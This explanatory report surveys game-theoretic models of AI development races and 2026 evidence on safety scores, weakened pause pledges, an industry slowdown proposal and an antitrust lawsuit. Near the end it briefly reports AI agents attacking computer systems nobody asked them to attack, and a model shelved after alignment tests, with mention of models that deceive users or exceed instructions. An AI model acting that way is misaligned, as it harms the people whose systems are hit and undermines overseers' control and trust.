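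Take two teams with capabilities of 0.8 and 0.6 and an enmity of 0.5, and let each know the other's capability. In the Nash equilibrium, where neither team can do better by changing only its own choice, the leader's safety is the gap $\Delta$ divided by the enmity, up to a maximum of 1:

$$s = \frac{\Delta}{e} = \frac{0.2}{0.5} = 0.4$$

The leader wins, and the chance of disaster is 60 per cent.

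The leader would like to be more careful, but the laggard would then overtake it. If the leader chose a safety of 0.5, the laggard could win with a safety just under 0.3, for an expected payoff of almost 0.3. Losing would give it only 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, so it would choose to win. If the leader chooses 0.4, the laggard needs a safety below 0.2 to win, which would give it an expected payoff below 0.2. It can get 0.2 by losing, so it lets the leader win.

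A gap of 0.4 would reduce the chance of disaster to 20 per cent, and a gap of 0.5 or more would remove it. If the teams were exactly level, they would drop all precautions and disaster would be certain. Enmity makes any gap more dangerous. With the original gap of 0.2, increasing enmity from 0.5 to 1 raises the chance of disaster from 60 to 80 per cent.

### More teams and more information

Armstrong and colleagues also calculate the average risk before anyone knows how capable the teams will be. This average depends on what the teams learn before they choose their precautions.

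In the simplest case they learn nothing, even about themselves. If one of $n$ teams cuts its safety by a tiny amount $\varepsilon$, its chance of winning rises by $\varepsilon/\mu$, and winning instead of losing is worth $s \times e$. But the team would have won anyway with probability $1/n$, and in that case it has made its own AI more dangerous for nothing. The gain and the loss balance when

$$\frac{se}{\mu} = \frac{1}{n}, \quad \text{so} \quad s = \frac{\mu}{en}$$

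up to a maximum of 1. Extra teams make everyone less careful, because each team is less likely to be the one whose precautions matter.

If each team knows only its own capability $x$, its safety is $x/(en - e + 1)$, so weak teams take the biggest risks. If every team knows all the teams' capabilities, the top team's safety again depends on its lead over the second team. The table gives the chance of disaster in each case, calculated from the paper's formulas with an enmity of 0.5. A high $\mu$ means that capability usually decides the race, and a low $\mu$ means that teams can gain a lot by skimping on precautions.

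| $\mu$ | Teams | Teams know nothing | Teams know their own capability | Teams know everyone's capability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 50% | 78% | 67% |
| 0.5 | 5 | 80% | 86% | 83% |
| 2 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 5 | 2 | 0% | 3% | 10% |
| 5 | 5 | 0% | 1% | 22% |

A race among five teams is usually more dangerous than a race between two. The exception is when $\mu$ is 5 and teams know only their own capability, because then only weak teams take risks, and the best of five teams is rarely weak.

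In this model, it is always at least as safe for teams not to know anyone's capability, including their own, as it is for them to know. When teams do know their own capability, learning about their rivals' raises the risk if $\mu$ is 2 or 5, because teams sometimes discover that they are closely matched. It lowers the risk if $\mu$ is 0.5, because most teams were already taking large risks and some now learn that they are too far apart for those risks to be worthwhile. Lowering the enmity between teams never increases the risk.

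### When the laggard is more dangerous than a close rival

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a wide gap looks safe because the laggard gives up. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, reaches a different result by letting rivals wait. In its model, states learn over time how to make a technology safer, and each decides whether to deploy it before it is safer. If the rivals are only moderately hostile, or the laggard is weak, the laggard does not deploy a risky version unless it catches up, so a close race is more dangerous. But a more hostile and fairly capable laggard will deploy a risky version while it is behind, and the shared risk falls if it catches up.

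A simplified calculation shows why both hostility and capability matter. Let a disaster cost the laggard 1 and losing cost it $e$, and assume that it will certainly lose if it waits. If it rushes, it wins with probability $w$, causes a disaster with probability $d$, and otherwise loses. Rushing is the better choice when

$$e > \frac{d}{w + d}$$

With a 30 per cent chance of winning and a 20 per cent chance of disaster, the laggard rushes if its enmity is above 0.4. If its chance of winning is only 5 per cent, it rushes only if its enmity is above 0.8. A laggard that catches up might win without rushing, so it has more reason to wait.

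The same calculation shows how safety research can increase the overall risk. Suppose that enmity is 0.5, the chance of winning is 30 per cent and the chance of disaster is 40 per cent. The laggard waits, because rushing is worthwhile only if its enmity exceeds 0.57. If researchers halve the chance of disaster to 20 per cent, the laggard rushes, and the overall risk rises from zero to 20 per cent. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe call this risk compensation. They find that it can weaken or reverse the benefit of making the riskiest technologies safer when rivals are not yet using them.

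*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) provides some experimental support for the idea that developers who fall behind become more reckless. Participants who were behind were more likely to choose unsafe development. They also responded to their opponent's earlier choices. Players in an experiment have far less to lose than a company or a state, so the result is better evidence of the direction of the effect than of its size.

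### Adding luck, and risk from the losers

The most capable team doesn't always make a discovery first. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, replace the rule that the highest score wins with a probability. If two states have scores $k_1$ and $k_2$, the first wins with probability

$$\frac{e^{mk_1}}{e^{mk_1} + e^{mk_2}}$$

where $e$ is now the mathematical constant 2.718 and $m$ is the decisiveness of the race. A lead of 0.2 gives a 55 per cent chance of winning when $m$ is 1 and a 98 per cent chance when $m$ is 20. As $m$ grows without limit, the model becomes that of Armstrong and colleagues.

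More decisive races are usually more dangerous, because a small cut in precautions raises the chance of winning by more. In the main illustration, which has an enmity of 0.9, letting states see each other's capabilities is riskier than having each know only its own when decisiveness ($m$) is above about 6, and safer when it is below that. The warning about too much information therefore applies mainly to races in which a small lead is nearly certain to win.

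Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate the harm from secrecy with the missile race of the late 1950s. The United States believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead and rushed to build its own missiles. In 1961 it learned that the Soviet Union had 4 missiles to its own 40. One case can't test the model, but it shows that a state can race because it wrongly believes a rival is ahead.

They also drop the assumption that only the winner can cause a disaster. When enmity is at its maximum and states don't know their capabilities, each state chooses half as much safety if the loser's precautions matter as much as the winner's. Its own precautions then control only half of the risk, but cutting them improves its chance of winning by as much as before. This version seems closer to frontier AI, where several developers release powerful models and any of them could do harm.

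### Developers that copy what works

*Evolutionary* models assume that developers copy whichever strategy has been working, rather than calculating the best response as in the models so far. *To regulate or not* (2019), by Han, Pereira, Lenaerts and others, describes a race of many rounds in which safe developers bear an extra cost and move at speed 1, while unsafe ones move faster but risk a setback that wipes out their own gains.

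Unsafe habits can spread when the prize for finishing is so large that costs hardly matter. Suppose unsafe developers are 1.5 times as fast but have a 50 per cent chance of a setback. Payoffs are per round, so finishing sooner is worth more, and the prize is 1 for a developer working at safe speed. Two safe developers split the prize and get 0.5 each. Two unsafe ones average 0.5 × 1.5 × 0.5 = 0.375 each, so everyone would be better off if all were safe. But an unsafe developer facing a safe one always finishes first and averages 0.75, while its rival gets nothing. In a population that is half safe and half unsafe, safe developers average 0.25 and unsafe ones 0.56, so others copy the unsafe ones.

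With this speed advantage, all developers do better if everyone is safe once the chance of a setback exceeds 33 per cent. But in the half-and-half population, safe developers do better than unsafe ones only when that chance exceeds 78 per cent. Between those two levels, developers that copy the more successful strategy can all end up worse off.

The model in *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020) also includes a chance that outsiders discover a team's disregard for safety and refuse to use its products, which makes unsafe work less profitable. Information about how careful rivals are can therefore reduce the pressure to neglect safety, even if information about how capable they are increases it.

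### Rivals that can watch and respond

Developers in the model by Armstrong and colleagues choose their precautions once. In Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), two firms can change speed at any time and react to each other. Safety knowledge advances at a steady rate $g$, measured as a fraction of the firms' top speed. If the more advanced firm gets ahead of that knowledge, both firms risk a disaster that would end their profits.

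The outcome depends on the hazard of racing, which is roughly the rate at which disaster would strike if both firms raced. Let $\alpha$ be how strongly a firm's own progress raises its profits and $\beta$ how strongly a rival's progress lowers them. The two cutoffs are

$$(1-g)(\alpha - \beta) \quad \text{and} \quad (1-g)\alpha$$

When danger is below the lower cutoff, constant racing is an equilibrium and lasting restraint is not. The reverse is true above the upper cutoff. Between the two, either can happen, depending on what each firm expects the other to do. With $\alpha = 2$, $\beta = 1$ and $g = 0.5$, the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1. If safety research speeds up so that $g = 0.9$, they fall to 0.1 and 0.2, making restraint possible at much lower levels of danger.

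When firms compete repeatedly, secrecy makes restraint harder. A firm that can hide its progress until it deploys a model can build a lead before its rival responds, so it gains more by breaking an agreement to hold back. *Racing to the Precipice* finds the opposite because its firms move only once and can't punish a rival that speeds up, so visible progress can provoke a race. In repeated competition, firms that see a rival speed up can punish it, which can keep an agreement going. Real developers release models every few months, so the repeated model probably describes them better.

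*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) challenges the idea that greater danger makes rivals more careful. In its model, every player suffers the same catastrophe, so the size of the catastrophe cancels out when a player compares waiting with deploying, and even an enormous one deters no one. The disagreement with Fudenberg and Koh is about whether a developer can lower the risk by holding back. Restraint gains a developer little if its rival will press ahead regardless, but the size of the danger matters a lot if the rival will slow down too.

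### What happens as developers are added

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety. When the same total resources are split among more firms, a larger share goes to speed and the risk rises. Beyond a critical number of firms, they keep racing even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value for them, because each would suffer from a rival's catastrophe anyway and may as well try to win (UChicago Harris, 2026).

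The effect of giving each firm more resources also depends on how many firms there are. When there are few, they can use extra resources to improve safety as well as speed. Limiting every developer's compute could therefore make an already concentrated industry more dangerous.

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, gives each new laboratory its own compute instead of dividing a fixed total. A laboratory in this model accepts another month of delay only if the delay lowers the cumulative hazard by at least

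$$Nr + \kappa(N-1)\pi$$

where $N$ is the number of laboratories, $r$ is the monthly discount rate, $\kappa$ measures how much an earlier arrival improves the odds of winning, and $\pi$ is the prize's share of the industry's value. The first term grows with $N$ because each laboratory counts only its own share of the danger it creates. The second grows because there are more rivals to take the prize from.

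| Laboratories | HHI if they are equal | Hazard cut needed for a month's delay | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5,000 | 5.0% | 53% |
| 3 | 3,333 | 8.3% | 75% |
| 4 | 2,500 | 10.6% | 81% |

The 75 per cent is an assumption that Gan takes from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. The other two percentages depend on it, so the table is evidence only of the direction of the effect. If a common rule set the pace of all three laboratories so as to maximise their joint payoff, the chance of catastrophe would be 6 per cent.

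UChicago Harris reports that if a company can convincingly commit to caution, its competitors should slow down too. In Gan's model, they slow down only a little. When one of three laboratories adopts the pace of the common rule, the other two cut research from 50 to 35 per cent of their compute, and the chance of catastrophe falls only to 57 per cent. Requiring every laboratory to spend 25 per cent of its compute on safety instead of 5, without limiting speed, would lower the risk only from 75 to 54 per cent, because the laboratories would also race faster.

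In most of these models, the reward goes to whoever finishes first. An article in Lawfare, a site about national security law, objects that AI has no finish line and that knowledge leaks, so a leader that speeds up often speeds up its competitors too. Leaks have opposite effects in different models. In *Racing to the Precipice*, a leak that closed the gap would make the leader less careful. In Gan's model, if every laboratory published its findings at once, none could get ahead and all would slow to the pace of the common rule. Real leaks are slow and partial, so they probably remove only some of the reward for speed.

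### The case for few developers and the case against

In 2019 Amanda Askell, Miles Brundage and Gillian Hadfield described responsible AI development as a collective action problem, in which each company may want the industry to be careful but can gain by cutting corners itself. They argued that companies are more likely to cooperate when they trust one another and when they would gain little by not cooperating.

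A standard calculation from the economics of cartels shows why a small group might find this easier. Let $n$ equal developers share a benefit each year as long as all of them stick to an agreed pace. A developer that cheats takes the whole benefit for one year, after which the agreement collapses and nobody gets anything. Sticking to the agreement is worthwhile only if a benefit next year is worth at least

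$$1 - \frac{1}{n}$$

of the same benefit now. That is 50 per cent for two developers, 80 per cent for five and 98 per cent for fifty. Five patient companies could plausibly keep such an agreement, but fifty probably could not.

The main objection is that the same arithmetic applies to price-fixing. Companies that can agree to slow down can also agree to charge more, or to support rules that keep newcomers out. Fudenberg and Koh note that critics warn that government intervention to slow AI could mainly protect the leading firms' profits. Gan suggests treating agreements on pace and safety differently from agreements on prices or output, but acknowledges that the model does not show that an antitrust exemption would be harmless.

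A small group of companies could also agree to go faster than the public would want if they ignore the harm to others. The common rule in Gan's model maximises the laboratories' joint payoff, which leaves out consumers and anyone else a catastrophe would harm. Outsiders may struggle to detect this, because a few companies that coordinate closely can also agree on what to disclose.

A developer or country with a commanding lead can take more care, but it may also have the power to ignore everyone else. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that an American race to superintelligence would raise the risk of war between great powers, of losing control of the technology, and of undermining liberal democracy. A model that counts only accidents would leave out the risks of war and of harm to liberal democracy.

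The argument for having few developers is strongest if their agreement covers only safety and pace, and if someone outside the group can check it. Such an agreement might not require a merger or a dominant leader. *The IAEA Solution* describes one in which a laggard gives up one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. When the rewards for being ahead are high, whether this kind of agreement can work depends on how far ahead the leader is.

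### Turning the models into measurements

An HHI reflects the number of developers and how unequal they are, but the models' predictions also depend on how hostile the developers are and what they know about each other. Two companies with equal compute have an index of 5,000, and two with 70 and 30 per cent of the compute have one of 5,800. If capability follows compute, the unequal pair is safer in *Racing to the Precipice*. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, the unequal pair can be more dangerous if the laggard is capable and hostile.

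The HHI also can't distinguish mergers that reduce the risk of disaster from mergers that don't, because it can rise in both cases. Suppose three developers have capabilities of 0.8, 0.7 and 0.3 and an enmity of 0.5, and they know each other's capabilities. The leader is 0.1 ahead, so the chance of disaster in the *Racing to the Precipice* model is 80 per cent. If the top two merge and keep a capability of 0.8, the HHI rises, the lead grows to 0.5 and the risk falls to zero. If the bottom two merge instead and keep a capability of 0.7, the HHI also rises, but the lead is still 0.1 and the risk is still 80 per cent.

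Closeness is the easiest of the missing quantities to measure, since analysts already express capability gaps in months. But the lead matters only relative to the delay that precautions would cause. If complete safety takes six months and enmity is 0.5, a leader in the same model needs a three-month lead to take every precaution. With a one-month lead, it can take only a third of them. Nobody knows how long complete safety would take, but developers could report how many weeks their tests add to a release.

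Hostility has no accepted measure. Shareholdings are a partial measure, because a company that owns part of a rival gains when that rival succeeds. If a trailing company would otherwise get nothing from the leader's success, a 20 per cent stake in the leader lowers its hostility from 1 to 0.8. Between countries, analysts might have to rely on signs such as export controls, which could reflect either hostility or caution.

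**Information** includes how long developers keep new models hidden, which corresponds to the lag in Fudenberg and Koh's model, and whether rivals can see each other's precautions as well as their capabilities. Public benchmark scores show a good deal about capability but almost nothing about precautions, which may be the worse combination for safety.

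## What the record shows about concentration and safety

Models of AI races differ on whether a few developers would be more careful than many. Several groups now score how carefully real AI companies behave, and in 2026 there were both broken safety pledges and deliberate delays. This record is useful, but there are too few frontier developers for it to settle the question.

### How the scores work

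The most detailed scores are in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). The institute, a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, collected evidence on nine companies up to 3 June 2026. Seven outside experts then graded the companies in six domains, such as risk assessment and governance, which cover 37 indicators in total. The institute converted the letter grades to numbers, from 4.3 for an A+ to 0 for an F, and averaged them within each domain and then across the six domains. Anthropic came first with 2.66, a C+, and the French developer Mistral came last with 0.33.

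Weighting the domains differently would hardly change the order of the five American developers, because their letter grades fall in the same order in all six domains, apart from ties.

Secrecy is a bigger problem, because an expert who sees no evidence of a safety practice can't tell whether the company lacks it or doesn't disclose it. Five of the nine companies answered the institute's survey, and they have the five highest scores. Answering gives the experts more evidence to credit and is itself one of the indicators, though careful companies may also be more willing to answer. Another indicator is whether a company has endorsed a call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe, which measures agreement with a policy more than it measures caution.

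*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) scores companies out of 100 only on what they disclose. The average fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, but part of the fall comes from changes to the index. According to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the researchers made the criteria stricter and added four companies, which scored 32, 26, 14 and 14. The other nine companies average about 48, so the newcomers account for about 8 of the 18 points.

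Some of the decline is probably real. Stanford reports that Meta fell from 60 to 31 and Mistral from 55 to 18. Stricter criteria alone are unlikely to explain such large drops, since IBM scored 95, 10 points above the previous year's best score.

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues scored 16 companies on eight promises from 2023. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 per cent, and the average was 54 per cent. The average for protecting model weights (the trained parameters) from theft was only 17 per cent. This score is hard to interpret because companies rarely disclose how they protect their weights. The Future of Life Institute left spending on this protection out of its own index for the same reason.

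### Safety scores beside compute

Spearman's rank correlation measures how closely two rankings agree. It is 1 if they match exactly and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. If $d$ is the difference between a developer's two ranks and $n$ is the number of developers, then

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum d^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

The compute ranks below come from Epoch AI's median estimates for the end of 2025.

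| Developer | Compute rank | Safety Index score | Safety rank | $d^2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1 | 2.28 | 2 | 1 |
| Google DeepMind | 2 | 2.01 | 3 | 1 |
| Anthropic | 3 | 2.66 | 1 | 4 |
| Meta | 4 | 1.32 | 4 | 0 |
| SpaceXAI (xAI in the index) | 5 | 0.65 | 5 | 0 |

The squared differences add up to 6, so the correlation is $1 - 36/120 = 0.7$.

With only five developers, a rank correlation of 0.7 between safety and compute could plausibly arise by chance. Five developers can be ranked in 120 ways. If safety had nothing to do with compute, every order would be equally likely, and 28 of the 120 would give a correlation at least as far from zero as 0.7 in either direction, a probability of 0.23. A correlation of 0.9 would have a probability of 0.08, still above the usual threshold of 0.05. Only a perfect match or a perfect reversal would fall below that threshold, with a probability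 of 2 in 120.

The compute ranking is also uncertain, and small changes to it move the correlation a long way:

| Change to the compute ranking | Correlation | Chance probability |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.7 | 0.23 |
| DeepMind above OpenAI | 0.6 | 0.35 |
| Meta above Anthropic | 0.4 | 0.52 |
| Anthropic above DeepMind | 0.9 | 0.08 |
| Anthropic first | 1.0 | 0.02 |

Anthropic was catching up with OpenAI during 2026, so the correlation may already be higher than 0.7. But if an analyst tried several dates and reported only the best match, the calculated probability of getting that match by chance would be too low.

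The positive correlation depends on Meta and SpaceXAI, which have the least compute and the lowest scores of the five companies. Among OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic, the correlation is −0.5.

Transparency scores show much the same pattern for the five companies. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the decline* puts OpenAI and Meta at the bottom of the six companies that the index has scored every year, a group that includes Google and Anthropic. xAI scored only 14. The correlation with compute is therefore 0.6 or 0.7, depending on whether Google or Anthropic scored higher. The pattern does not hold beyond these five companies. IBM scored highest overall and AI21 Labs scored highest of the six, but neither is among the largest users of compute.

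Adding the other four companies in the Safety Index (Mistral and the Chinese developers Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek) would make the sample larger but harder to interpret. Epoch AI has no comparable compute estimates for them. If each uses less compute than SpaceXAI, the correlation across all nine companies is between 0.67 and 0.9, whatever the order of those four, and the probability of a correlation that strong arising by chance is about 0.06 or less. However, the four also differ from the five American companies in home country and in how they release models, so compute may have little to do with their low scores.

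### Other reasons for the differences

Anthropic's founders started the company partly to show that careful development was possible. They might have behaved the same way with half or twice the compute. Their beliefs could easily explain Anthropic's first place, and none of the other four companies in the sample has similar founders to compare it with.

A company's home country affects both what it must do and what it publishes. The Future of Life Institute gave its experts a guide to Chinese regulation for this reason, and it attributes the ratings of Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud largely to their regulatory environment. Country doesn't fully explain the grades, since the three failing ones went to one company each from the United States, China and Europe.

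Open release also lowers some scores. Anyone who downloads a model's weights can train its safeguards away, and one of the index's indicators covers protection against this. Whitehead (2026), in *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, reports that open-weight models also did worst in a new comparison of how models behave as autonomous agents. But releasing weights gives outside researchers more to inspect, and tests of a model's behaviour don't measure that benefit.

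Causation could also run from safety to compute, if a reputation for safety attracts staff, as well as customers and investors whose money pays for more compute. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, describes part of this process. He asks recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices made them join, and writes that those companies then become much more interested in the practice. He calls this a "race to the top". If it works as described, close competition for researchers can make rivals more careful. The evidence is one chief executive's account, though, and a stronger test would check whether rivals adopted particular practices soon after losing candidates over them.

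Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Anthropic also speeds up the technological race by staying near the front to set an example. Amodei accepts the tension, because an example has more force when the leader sets it.

Even without these complications, the correlation would only show whether bigger developers are more careful, not whether a concentrated industry is safer. All the developers are in the same industry, with the same HHI, so together they provide only one observation. Learning how concentration affects safety requires comparing different times or industries.

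### Whether closer rivals became less careful

The clearest sign of race dynamics over time is the weakening of the companies' own safety policies. The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally if their models approached dangerous thresholds. Some now make a pause depend on what competitors do. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) interpreted this as the erosion of a voluntary system that governments had not yet replaced with anything durable.

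A clause about competitors is direct evidence that rivals influence how careful a company is willing to be. It is weaker evidence that closer rivals caused the change, because a company could use its competitors as an excuse to escape a burdensome promise. Conditional promises can even support restraint, as in race models where developers respond to one another.

By mid-2026 Anthropic and OpenAI had both endorsed having the option to slow or pause development, and DeepMind's chief executive had expressed support for a pause. According to the institute, all three wanted several companies in several countries, including China, to stop at the same time on terms others could verify. None offered to go first or defined what would start or end a pause.

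Safety Index grades have also slipped since the winter of 2025. Of the eight companies with an earlier grade, four received a lower one, three stayed the same and only Meta improved. But the institute had added two indicators and a new expert, which makes the grades harder to compare. It is also unclear how much closer rivals had become, since open-weight models fell slightly further behind on general capability over roughly the same period.

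Testing time would be a more direct measure of haste, but developers don't publish it in a consistent form. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that OpenAI was giving testers days to examine new models, down from months. OpenAI attributed the reduction partly to automated tests, so the reduction doesn't show how much less testing it did.

Governments can also affect the time between training and release. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to the public on 9 July 2026 after a preview for "trusted partners" only. Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #77*, attribute the limited preview to a request from the US government. In June the Commerce Department had ordered Anthropic to suspend Claude Fable 5 within days of its release. A longer gap may therefore reflect official pressure as much as the developer's own caution.

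Release dates are easy to collect but hard to interpret. Hiscott and colleagues covered new models from OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Meta in the same July newsletter, and in November OpenAI matched Anthropic's new model within eight days. Such clusters are common even when nobody is reacting to anybody. If four rivals each release $r$ models a year at random times, the chance that at least one of them does so within $w$ days of a given release, before or after, is

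$$1 - e^{-8rw/365}$$

If each developer releases six models a year, there is a 60 per cent chance that a rival will release a model within a week of any given release. A developer moving a release forward after hearing about a rival's plans would be stronger evidence than close release dates, but showing this would require internal schedules.

Late safety documents are more telling because they show that a developer prioritized release over documentation. Google was so slow to publish a model card and technical report for Gemini 2.5 that British lawmakers questioned whether it had kept its commitments, according to Stanford HAI, and Meta published no technical report for Llama 4.

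### The slowdown of 2026

In July 2026 more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to slow automated AI development. In it, they acknowledged "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow", according to *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026). This is some of the best evidence for race dynamics, because it comes from people inside several competing companies.

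*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), published on 12 September, proposes a plan to slow frontier AI development. Outside evaluators would work inside each company, companies in democracies would agree on limits to the rate of progress, and governments would then seek an agreement with authoritarian states. OpenAI's Sam Altman, SpaceXAI's Elon Musk and DeepMind's Demis Hassabis publicly agreed the same day.

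Concentration helps explain how fast this happened. At the end of 2025, those four companies' laboratories used about 84 per cent of the compute in Epoch AI's comparison of five laboratories, so a few people could commit most American frontier AI development to a position in one day. But the group did not include Meta or any Chinese developer, and it is easy to agree in public.

Concentration barely changed in the few months between the retreat from pause pledges and the call for a slowdown, so it doesn't explain the timing. Amodei gives two other reasons: AI had begun to speed up its own development, and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. This fits Fudenberg and Koh's model, in which rivals can restrain themselves once the danger is high enough. Pressure from officials may also have mattered. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim,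 Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that a White House task force has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors.

OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October, because the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026). A simple race model would predict that a company with Anthropic so close behind, or ahead, would release it anyway. OpenAI lost little by shelving the model, since GPT-6.2 Astra brought it roughly level with Anthropic in November. Customers also dislike models that deceive them or exceed their instructions, so OpenAI may have had a commercial reason to hold the model back as well.

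Anthropic delayed the pretraining of its next model, the long first stage of training, by at least six weeks, from November to January. Amodei wrote that the company wanted better alignment and security first and that no incident had prompted the delay. In the passage, quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), he called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

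The six-week delay may postpone dangerous capabilities by much less than six weeks. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) gives the AI Futures Project's median estimate as 2 to 3 days, or 5 to 7 per cent of the delay, though the group thinks this is slightly too low. The estimate is small because Anthropic's other research continues in the meantime.

Anthropic is also trying a rule that it must wait 14 days before using a new frontier model for AI research. Lifland expects this to matter more if the company keeps it up, because the wait would recur with every new model:

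| Measure | Median delay to full automation of AI research | Median delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait, kept up throughout | about 2 weeks | about 4 weeks |
| 60 to 90-day wait for each improvement, from January 2027 | about 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |

These figures come from a model with very wide uncertainty, but they show why the length of an announced pause is a poor measure of restraint. What the company does during the pause matters too. One commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic had just finished a round of pretraining and would use its chips for later stages of training, which it might have done anyway. Another replied to such doubts by pointing to other sacrifices, including moving a significant number of researchers from capabilities to safety. A record of how Anthropic used its compute from November to January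 would largely resolve these doubts.

### Regulatory capture and antitrust law

Regulatory capture happens when companies shape rules to serve themselves. Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (2026) that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, used the phrase for Amodei's November proposals. In *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, Hanley and Rao (2026) call the industry's request for an antitrust exemption a "ruse". The Trump administration also criticized the request, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*.

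The charge is plausible, because a slower race would save the leading companies billions of dollars and they can bear the fixed cost of audits more easily than a newcomer can. But some of Amodei's proposals count against it, such as leaving AI companies fully liable for harm and letting states pass stricter laws than Congress. The details of the rules matter more than the motives, because the same company could sincerely want rules with opposite effects. A speed limit on only the most capable models would restrain the leaders most, while a costly licence for every developer would protect them from new rivals.

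Antitrust law makes it risky for competitors to agree on a slower pace, whatever their motives. On 18 September four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google under the Sherman Act, alleging that they had illegally agreed to improve their products more slowly. Stan (2026) reports in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* that the complaint relies almost entirely on executives' public statements and doesn't allege that the safety concerns are fake. The statements include Amodei's remark that some conversations would need a narrow waiver from antitrust law, and Altman's statement two days later that OpenAI would not wait for one.

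The plaintiffs accept that each company may slow down on its own, so they don't object to the kind of restraint Anthropic showed in its six-week delay. But this is also the kind that puts a company at the greatest disadvantage when it has close rivals.

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, asked antitrust experts in *AI & Antitrust* (2026) whether agreements to slow AI needed special protection. Most rejected an exemption but would welcome guidance, which could include business review letters, in which the Justice Department states whether it would challenge a company's proposed plan. One expert warned that industries have a long history of setting anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. Another thought a Supreme Court precedent might bar agencies from weighing safety benefits against lost competition.

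### The data a proper test would need

A proper test would follow the same developers over time. Let $y_{it}$ be how cautious developer $i$ is in quarter $t$, measured for example by days of testing before release. A simple model is

$$y_{it} = a_i + b \times \text{gap}_{it} + c \times \text{HHI}_t + \dots$$

where the gap is the distance in months to the nearest rival, and the dots stand for other influences such as new laws and dangerous incidents. The term $a_i$ absorbs anything about a developer that stays the same, including its home country and most of its founders' beliefs.

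Even this would work better for studying closeness than concentration. Five developers over eight quarters provide 40 observations of caution, and the gap can differ in each. But the HHI is the same for every developer in a given quarter, so it has only eight values. If laws, incidents and the HHI all changed together, the data couldn't separate their effects. Adding developers to the one-off comparison would not help much either, because detecting a true correlation of 0.7 four times out of five takes about 14 independent developers, and detecting a correlation of 0.5 takes about 30, more than there are at the frontier.

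Analysts would also need information that companies now keep private: when training ended, when outside testers got access, how capable the internal models were, and which releases they quietly delayed or cancelled. The evaluators Anthropic has started to let inside the company could collect these dates and publish them after a delay to protect commercial plans.

The release of a much stronger model than expected would be especially useful to study. Analysts could compare the testing time rivals had already scheduled for their next models with the time they actually allowed. The rivals' founders, home countries and release policies would not have changed, so a sudden cut in testing would be good evidence that the closer race had caused it.
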